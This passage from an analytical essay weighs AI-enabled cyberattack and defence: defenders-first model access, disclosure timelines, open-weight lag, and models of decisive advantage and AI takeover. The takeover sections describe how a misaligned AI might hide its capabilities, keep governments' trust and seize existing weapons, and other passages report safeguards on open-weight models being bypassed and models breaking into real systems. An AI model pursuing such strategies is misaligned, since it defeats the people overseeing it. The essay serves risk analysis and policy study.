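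More worryingly, VulnCheck's count of findings marked as duplicates rose from two on 8 September to more than 1,600 on 2 November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else, possibly an attacker, is to discover the flaw. So far, VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful early repairs would also keep the number low.

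The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's figures because the company wouldn't release the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to judge the programme when doing so matters most.

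### When repair is faster than spread

Suppose a capability appears in month 0, open-weight models match it after m months, and repairing a particular system takes r months. Giving defenders access first protects that system only if r is smaller than m. Otherwise, anyone who can download a model has r − m months to attack the system.

For Mythos Preview, m was about five months. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had similar hacking skills. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai also gave trusted partners access first and launched a service that scans code for flaws. But it published the weights within weeks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

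Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The six-to-seven-month lag on Barry's broader index suggests that the model had not matched Mythos at everything, so m may be longer than five months for some skills.

Some organizations finished repairs well before that deadline. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by late May. Companies that used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies control their code and pay people to maintain it.

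Open-source projects are in a worse position. A serious flaw that Mythos found took two weeks to fix on average, so a maintainer with twenty such flaws who fixes them one at a time needs 40 weeks, or about nine months. If m is five months, they will fix only ten or eleven before attackers have a comparable model. For open-source software as a whole, the two tallies imply about 3,500 new reports and about 530 new fixes between May and November. At that rate, clearing the existing backlog would take more than four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

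Writing the fix is also just one part of r. A fix protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Some hospitals and factories take months to install updates because they can't easily switch off their equipment.

From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 90-day limit was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same bug for months, but Anthropic now sees other people rediscovering bugs more often. It will agree separate timetables for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

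A shorter deadline may make well-staffed companies hurry, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. If they miss the deadline, the flaw is published while attackers can still exploit it. Anthropic offers maintainers suggested fixes and free access to its tools, which should help more than the deadline. But its free scanning service sends them findings that no human has reviewed, so the maintainers have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that many programs use, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from that service.

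Defenders also need time to make new repairs each time a new frontier model arrives. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the one Mythos first defeated, and with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A software firm that has just repaired the flaws Mythos found may now have to repair others that only these models can find.

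OpenAI has used a different form of defenders-first access for its new models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The public can use the model for other work in the meantime, so the delay withholds fewer benefits. However, the arrangement depends on safeguards that reliably separate hacking from ordinary programming, and attackers will try to get around them.

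In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is mildly reassuring, but the model's weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

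### A discovery too dangerous to share with most defenders

Glasswing's partners learned exactly what was wrong with their software, but in a more recent case most defenders know only that something is wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

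The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The remedy is therefore to switch to those standards.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't threaten any system in use, so nobody needed time for repairs.

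This time, the repair will be slow. Both companies had expected to take several years to switch their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. So r could be almost seven months even for two of the world's best-equipped companies, and banks, governments and makers of old devices may need much longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

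Nobody outside the companies can estimate m with any confidence. The models that found the weaknesses are unreleased, so open-weight models may be further behind than usual. But two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. The announcement may help those others by showing there is something to find.

The warning was also hard to deliver. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. On the same day, it and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Keeping the algorithms secret makes it harder for an attacker to repeat the discovery, but it also prevents a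 bank from checking which of its systems are weak, so the bank has to follow the general advice and replace them all.

### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic chose the organisations that received Mythos Preview, and planned to add more by working with "US and allied governments". Choosing the recipients gives the company and those governments a great deal of power, because an organisation that can use the model to find and fix flaws could also use it to attack those who don't yet have access.

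The cryptography case shows why other countries might object to giving defenders access first. The NSA protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign communications, and the US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did. The government's call to replace the affected systems suggests that it did not want to keep exploiting the weaknesses, but foreign governments cannot check what it did with the information before then.

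Small organisations complain that they start late. An organisation that waits d months for access is safe only if d + r is smaller than m. If m is five months, an organisation that gets access after three months has two months left for all its repairs. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

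Early access for large companies protects some of their customers. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital that installs the update benefits without using Mythos itself. But Microsoft won't fix the hospital's custom-built booking system, or a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

Leaving out too many defenders could also shorten the interval. Countries and companies that can't get the best closed models have good reason to welcome open-weight alternatives. So do defenders when hosted models refuse their requests, as happened at Hugging Face. But attackers get open-weight models too. Giving more defenders access would increase the risk of leaks, but fewer legitimate organisations would depend on open releases for their security.

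Early access also benefits incumbents. Glasswing's launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, and they could secure their products before smaller competitors could. Anthropic gained publicity from what Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". The policy may still be right, since flaws in the most widely used software endanger the most people, but these benefits are a reason to publish the criteria for access and have someone other than the developer apply them.

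Toner limits her argument to misuse because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. The timeline gives another reason for that limit. If the attacker is the developer's own misaligned model, or an executive who controls the model, m is zero. Defenders then can't make repairs in time unless they foresaw the capability and prepared for it before the model existed.

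## How large a lead would make a takeover possible

An attacker inside a leading AI company gets each new AI capability before anyone else. Whether the rest of the world could still defeat the attacker depends on how far behind it is and how quickly the attacker can turn that lead into power.

### Turning a lead into domination

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. An actor can have such an advantage without using it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the world. It may not have been able to, since it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. So even a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was not clearly decisive.

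*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain a large enough advantage to take over. To do so, the leader would probably need to improve its AI very quickly, act before its rivals noticed, and have enough computing power and physical force. Its rivals would also need to lack any secure way to retaliate.

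A lead is of little use if rivals soon close it, so it matters how fast the leader improves. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the research that improves AI, and progress would become very fast. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the developer whose AI systems are best at this research to improve fastest, so that even a small lead keeps widening. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Public models show no sign of this yet. The best open-weight model is still only about three months behind the leading public model, though unreleased models may be much further ahead.

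Rivals who see the danger in time can copy the leader's methods, pool their computers, or cut off its electricity. The leader must therefore hide what its system can do, or persuade people to trust it, until rivals can no longer respond. Hugging Face caught the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July, but a system planning a takeover would presumably take more care to hide.

Computing power determines how many copies of an AI system can run, and the attacker needs physical force to protect its chips and power stations. A system without much of either might still do enormous damage to a country by hacking or with a biological weapon, but without gaining control of it. Human plotters may need less force of their own, because soldiers who expect them to win may stand aside.

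Retaliation is the hardest obstacle for an attacker to remove. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can threaten to destroy a far more advanced enemy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, argues that superintelligence could overcome even this threat, with better sensors and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. But other countries would probably see so many factories going up by satellite, and might attack before they were finished.

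### Gradual progress and the conquistadors

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump in AI ability. Gradual progress would not necessarily keep developers close together, because it can still be very fast by historical standards, and the faster technology advances, the more each month of lead is worth. For example, an army with the weapons of 1945 would have crushed one with the weapons of 1915. If research went ten times as fast, a three-year lead would create the same gap.

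This argument works only if rivals' delays shrink more slowly than progress speeds up. Some delays may not shrink much, since a data centre takes a long time to build even with better algorithms. Followers may shorten other delays by using AI to copy the leader and by training their models on the leader's outputs.

In 2020 Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests to argue that the advantage needed for a takeover might also be smaller than people expect. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Each empire had millions of people. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but they were no more intelligent than their opponents. Kokotajlo also stressed their experience and political cunning, which suggests that an AI might not need to be far better than humans at everything.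 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

One weakness of the analogy with the Spanish conquests is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor who had just driven Cortés out of the capital. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca ruler whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. An AI might use a disease too, but then the outcome would depend on how well people had prepared for one.

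Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, who did much of the fighting and then came under Spanish rule themselves. His success is therefore evidence that a small group can end up ruling a divided empire, but poor evidence that 500 people can defeat a united one. An AI could recruit human allies in the same way.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample because they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition, which landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom survived. The Aztecs had never met Europeans and could not build guns and ships in two years, whereas an AI company's rivals know what it is working on and may have something similar within months. The conquistadors are a better comparison for a leader whose rivals cannot copy it in time than for one that is slightly ahead of many competitors.

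### Why months alone mislead

If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months has a system 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rivals'. A six-month lead makes the leader's system 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

There is no single measure of capability, but the length of the tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea of d. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate that the length AI can complete was doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be at each of these rates.

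| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A system that can handle tasks 3.3 times as long is not necessarily 3.3 times as good at winning a conflict, because the value of a lead depends on which tasks the conflict requires. For example, if repairing a power grid after an attack is a twelve-hour task, a twofold lead could decide the outcome when the defenders' system can handle only six-hour tasks. Even a tenfold lead might make no difference if both systems can already do the repair.

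Faster progress helps the leader even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another and both double their capability every four months. The leader's system is then twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts doubling every two months, while the follower continues at the old pace. Four months later, the leader is still four months ahead, but its system is four times as capable as the follower's. In general, for a fixed lead in months, halving the leader's doubling time squares the ratio of the two systems' capabilities.

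By then, the follower has reached the level at which the leader automated its research. If the follower can automate its own research too, it will stay four months behind, and the ratio will stay at four. But if it lacks the chips to run thousands of AI researchers, the ratio will be eight after another four months and will keep doubling. The claim that a small lead must keep widening therefore depends on followers being unable to automate their research as the leader did.

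### How far numbers can make up for quality

Even a much more capable attacker might not win if many defenders act together, as advocates of wide access hope. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple laws for how far numbers make up for quality in battle.

Lanchester's linear law applies when each fighter can face only one opponent at a time, as when soldiers with spears meet in a narrow pass. A side's strength is then its number of fighters multiplied by their quality. His square law applies when everyone can shoot at everyone else, so the larger side can concentrate its fire on the smaller one. Strength is then quality multiplied by the square of the number of fighters.

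The square comes from how losses build up. Let A be the number of attackers and α their quality, meaning how many opponents each one can put out of action per hour. Let B and β be the same for the defenders. Then:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the left-hand equation by αA and the right-hand one by βB makes both equal to −αβAB, so αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If αA² is larger at the start, the attackers will still have fighters left when the defenders have none.

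Suppose one attacker of quality 50 faces ten defenders of quality 1. The attacker and each defender represent forces of the same size, so either side can lose part of its force.

| How they fight | Defenders' strength | Attacker's strength | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one combat (linear law) | 10 | 50 | Attacker |
| All ten together (square law) | 100 | 50 | Defenders |
| One defender after another (square law) | 1 in each fight | 50, falling to 40 | Attacker |

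The ten defenders win with about seven of their forces left if they fight together, but if the attacker meets them one at a time, it beats all ten and keeps 89% of its force. The defenders have the same numbers and weapons in both cases, so having many defenders helps only if they can respond together.

The answer also depends on which law is used. Some analysts of modern warfare use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws. That would give the ten defenders a strength of about 32, and they would lose.

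If fighting quality rose in proportion to capability, an attacker would need a lead of 3.3 doublings to match ten defenders under the linear law and 6.6 under the square law. If capability doubled every 3.5 months, those leads would be about 12 and 23 months. If it doubled every month, they would be 3.3 and 6.6 months, so a six-month lead would defeat ten defenders that fought separately but not ten that fought together.

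These figures are only an illustration, because a conflict between AI systems would differ from a gun battle. Lanchester's square law doesn't apply to weapons that hit many targets at once, or to a first strike that leaves the other side unable to strike back. A cyberattack could do both. If all ten defenders ran the same software, an attacker might disable them all through a single flaw.

A digital attacker can also run as many copies of itself as its computing power allows. If it controlled half of the world's AI chips, it could run about as many copies as all the defenders combined, and even a small advantage in quality would win under either law. But a stolen or escaped model with 1% of the chips would be outnumbered 99 to 1, so to match the defenders it would need to be 99 times as good under the linear law and about 9,800 times as good under the square law. Counting companies is therefore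 a poor way to judge how well defended the world is, because ten companies that together own few chips are weaker than two that own most of them.

### Six months or three

Lanchester's laws apply only once both sides are ready to fight, but an attacker with a lead will try to strike before the others are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. In their simplest version, the attacker wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the defender's lag plus the time the defender needs to prepare a defence.

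For example, the attacker is almost certain to win if the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes about 6 days and the defence takes about 3. Its chance is only about 0.3% if the lag averages 15 days and the attack takes about 30, with the defence still taking about 3. An attacker that wants to rule alone must win this race against every defender while dividing its resources among them. A system that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to spend its time on defence.

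Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about these quantities in July 2025, in a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan for seizing power by force, such as an attack with biological weapons, and that a company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he feared that a friendly system six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the hostile system might think of a strategy that the friendly one had missed or find a way to sabotage its defences.

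Kokotajlo would have been more hopeful if several American companies had stayed within three months of the leader even during an intelligence explosion, and if at least one of them had an AI that was really on humanity's side. He thought this unlikely because the extra work of making an AI safe would probably set a company back by more than three months, so the careful companies would fall out of the leading group.

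Davidson replied that a large-scale rollout of physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would take years, so a six-month delay "seems fine". In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race, if an attack takes 24 months to prepare and the defenders are six months behind, they have 18 months to get their defences ready. Davidson added that this should make people happier about a world where only one company learns how to make AI safe.

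A company could spend several months on safety and still defend everyone else if Davidson is right. But if Kokotajlo is right, preventing a takeover requires a lead too short for that work, so the conditions for safety conflict.

Kokotajlo agreed that good countermeasures might prevent the AI from winning with a single attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he thought countermeasures wouldn't be enough to win the war. By that point in the story, the hostile AI controls a huge force of robots and drones made in the United States and China. France, for example, could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to that army.

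The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that the US government might buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded all its forces. Kokotajlo replied that this would slow the country down in its race with China. In the story, officials also already trust the leading company's AI, which is better than any human at persuading them to keep trusting it.

Davidson's argument is strong when an attacker has to build its own factories and weapons, since even a brilliant design takes time to manufacture. It is weaker when the attacker can take over existing ones. In *AI 2027*, governments build the robot army themselves because they believe the AI is loyal. Construction takes years and happens in the open, but nobody uses that time to prepare a defence. A six-month lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader already has a powerful government's trust.

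### Acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the leading companies' progress is speeding up, which would make a lead of any given length worth more. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

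METR's central estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this reasoning.

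METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, which doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This may be because the other developers had sped up less, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

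The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The same new training method may have sped up each company once, at different times. On this account, OpenAI pulled ahead for a while and then Anthropic caught up, so OpenAI's early lead did not reinforce itself in the way the dominance doctrine predicts.

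Whether open-weight models have fallen further behind in hacking ability depends on which estimate of the speedup in AI progress is used. They were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026, so the middle of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, 5.5 months of it equaled about 10.5 months at the old pace, and the gap in ability had grown. If progress was 1.4 times as fast, it equaled 7.7 months, and the gap had hardly changed. This calculation is rough, and METR's estimates don't measure hacking in particular, but it shows how a lag can shrink in months without the followers getting any closer in ability.

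Unreleased models make the gap even harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of internal models rule out that interpretation. Rivals who can't see those scores could therefore underestimate how far behind they are.

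The other evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the initial stage of its training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

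Capability doesn't necessarily rise seven times as fast when loss falls seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

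OpenAI's loss might also have fallen suddenly because the company was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-off, and it may have narrowed the gap between OpenAI and its competitors.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's loss over time, which has also fallen. But OpenAI had measured its loss on a private dataset drawn from its own code, so we can't tell from the two companies' figures which one is ahead. The November evidence supports using a shorter doubling time in the lead formula, but it doesn't show how long anyone's lead is.

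### Bargains that a shifting balance undermines

A large lead doesn't have to end in a fight, because both sides could avoid heavy losses by agreeing on terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to examine when such agreements fail. The model treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Suppose humans and AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and the war would destroy 20. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, half of the remaining 80, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

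A peaceful split is harder to keep when one side is getting stronger. If the AI systems' chance of victory later rises to 90%, they can expect 72 from a war and have no reason to accept less, which leaves humans at most 28. The AI systems could promise in advance to keep the shares equal, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they were stronger. Humans who foresaw this might attack while the odds were still even, and the AI systems, expecting that, might attack first.

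Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a country acting to prevent a shift in power. A government falling behind in AI might have a similar reason to attack the leader's data centres. A moderate lead is therefore dangerous in a different way from an overwhelming one, because the leader may not yet be able to dominate anyone, but its rivals may think this is their last chance to stop it.

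The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Goldstein draws on earlier research suggesting that rational opponents can often adjust their bargains to a gradual shift, while a sudden one leaves the weaker side little time to find allies or build its strength. AI progress could be sudden because models sometimes gain abilities unpredictably, or because AI systems might start improving themselves.

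Some compromises between humans and an AI system would change the balance of power. Letting the system improve itself a little would strengthen its position in the next negotiation, while agreeing to an off-switch would weaken it. The two sides may also disagree about who would win a war, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans and AI have never fought one. Secrecy around unreleased models could cause similar disagreements between governments.

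Goldstein's reasoning applies when the two sides are close enough in power that war would seriously harm both. He excludes systems so much stronger than humans that they would have no need to bargain. That is roughly what a decisive strategic advantage means, so any agreement has to be made before anyone has one.

Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capability to keep power from shifting too fast for an agreement to last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November. According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Companies could also use the wait to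 find better training methods, and capability might then jump when they crossed the limit.

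## Whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have AI

Even if a criminal gang and a hospital run the same AI model, one of them may gain more from it. The offence–defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. If AI lowers attackers' costs more than defenders', sharing comparable systems with both sides makes people less safe.

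*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, such as how often attacks happen, how much damage they do, or how difficult they are. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for someone designing a firewall, but anyone who publishes a model's weights gives the same tool to attackers and defenders, and needs some idea of who will gain more from it.

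### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many conflicts, when attackers and defenders increase their spending in the same proportion, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Some earlier definitions of the offense-defense balance implied that nothing would change. Under those definitions, if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million should just beat $2 million.

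If a country can afford to wall off only half of its border, an invader can go around the wall. If both sides' budgets double, the wall can cover the whole border, leaving the invader no gap. France's fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army attacked through the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model software in a similar way. Suppose a program has N hidden flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that defenders missed, and the expected number of these is:

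A × (1 − D/N)

If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the attackers can expect nine usable ones, because the defenders will probably have found only one of the same ten. If each side finds 50, the attackers can expect 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls to nine again. If the defenders find all 100, the attackers have none, however much they spend.

This pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack, which isn't always possible. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, 1% of the missiles get through, so one gets through if the attacker fires 100, and 100 get through if it fires 10,000, even if the ship still has two interceptors for each missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one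 another's way. They thought defensive drones might do better because drones can hover and coordinate.

The software model also assumes that defenders invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers gain if they invest in AI and a company invests nothing in defence, whatever the theory predicts when both sides spend heavily.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. By late November 2026, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If defenders repair a share f of the flaws they find, the attackers' expected number of usable flaws becomes A × (1 − f × D/N). The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

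| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

Better tools for finding software flaws favour defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Below that level, each improvement gives attackers more flaws to exploit. The same AI model could therefore make Firefox safer, because Mozilla pays people to fix it, but make a library maintained by two volunteers more dangerous.

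Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered what happens if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who make repairs, because they fix the flaws attackers would have found. In 2019 the best available evidence suggested that such overlap was rare, but Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that automated tools might increase it. Anthropic now reports that different people rediscover the same bugs more often. This favours wide access, because a software firm that runs the same open-weight model as its attackers can find many of the flaws they will find. But overlap hurts a maintainer with a long list of unrepaired flaws, because an attacker with a similar model will probably find many of them.

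In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They thought it would decisively favour defenders in the long run if tools could find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers introduced new ones. Nobody knows whether that will happen, partly because AI also writes code, and introduces flaws, much faster than people did then.

### Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

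A few researchers have pitted AI attackers against AI defenders and counted who won. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 15-minute matches of capture the flag, a hacking game in which each team tries to steal hidden files from the other's computer while protecting its own. The two teams in each match received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack and another to defend, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own computer, while the attacking agent was given only its target's network address.

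The result depended on what counted as a successful defence. The table gives the share of the 46 teams that succeeded by each standard.

| What counted as success | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: repairing a flaw and keeping all services running | 23.9% |
| Defence: doing both, with no intrusion at any point | 15.2% |

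Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the easiest standard, but not when they also had to keep the computer working. Several agents broke services while trying to protect them, often by changing settings that were already fine.

Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. Under the strictest standard, the 95% confidence interval for the attackers' advantage runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, so the attackers may have been well ahead. Breaking into a computer and repairing one flaw are also such different tasks that comparing their success rates does little to show which side would win a longer fight. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for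 Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of this kind.

Similar contests have also been inconclusive. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports 20-minute matches on ten machines in which the model alias1 played against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and most ended in ties. In a later study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), some agents received strategic advice based on a map of possible attack routes. In one game, teams whose defender had the advice won 57.1% of matches and lost 28.6%, while teams whose attacker had it won 33.3% and lost 42.9%. In another, teams with an advised defender won 25% and lost 15%, while those with an advised attacker won 19% and lost 23.8%. Every agent used the same model, so the defenders' gain came from better planning, and attackers could presumably get better advice too.

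DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well AI could repair software when nobody was attacking it. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, or about 77%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152.

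The gap between finding and fixing flaws was far smaller for the DARPA systems than in Project Glasswing. But those systems only had to produce a repair that passed the organisers' tests, without having to persuade a volunteer to review it or a hospital to install it.

AISI's latest test had the opposite limitation, since it measured attack with almost nobody defending. Two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' own protections, and a router misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than intended.

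The best evidence of what 2026 models can do in an attack comes from a network without active defenders. The contests with defenders on both sides used much weaker models and lasted minutes. A much better test would put the strongest current models on both sides for several days, but no published contest has done this yet. A break-in or a repair costs under $200, so neither side needs to ration its attempts, and the outcome depends more on whether somebody is watching and how quickly repairs reach users.

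### The attacks of autumn 2026

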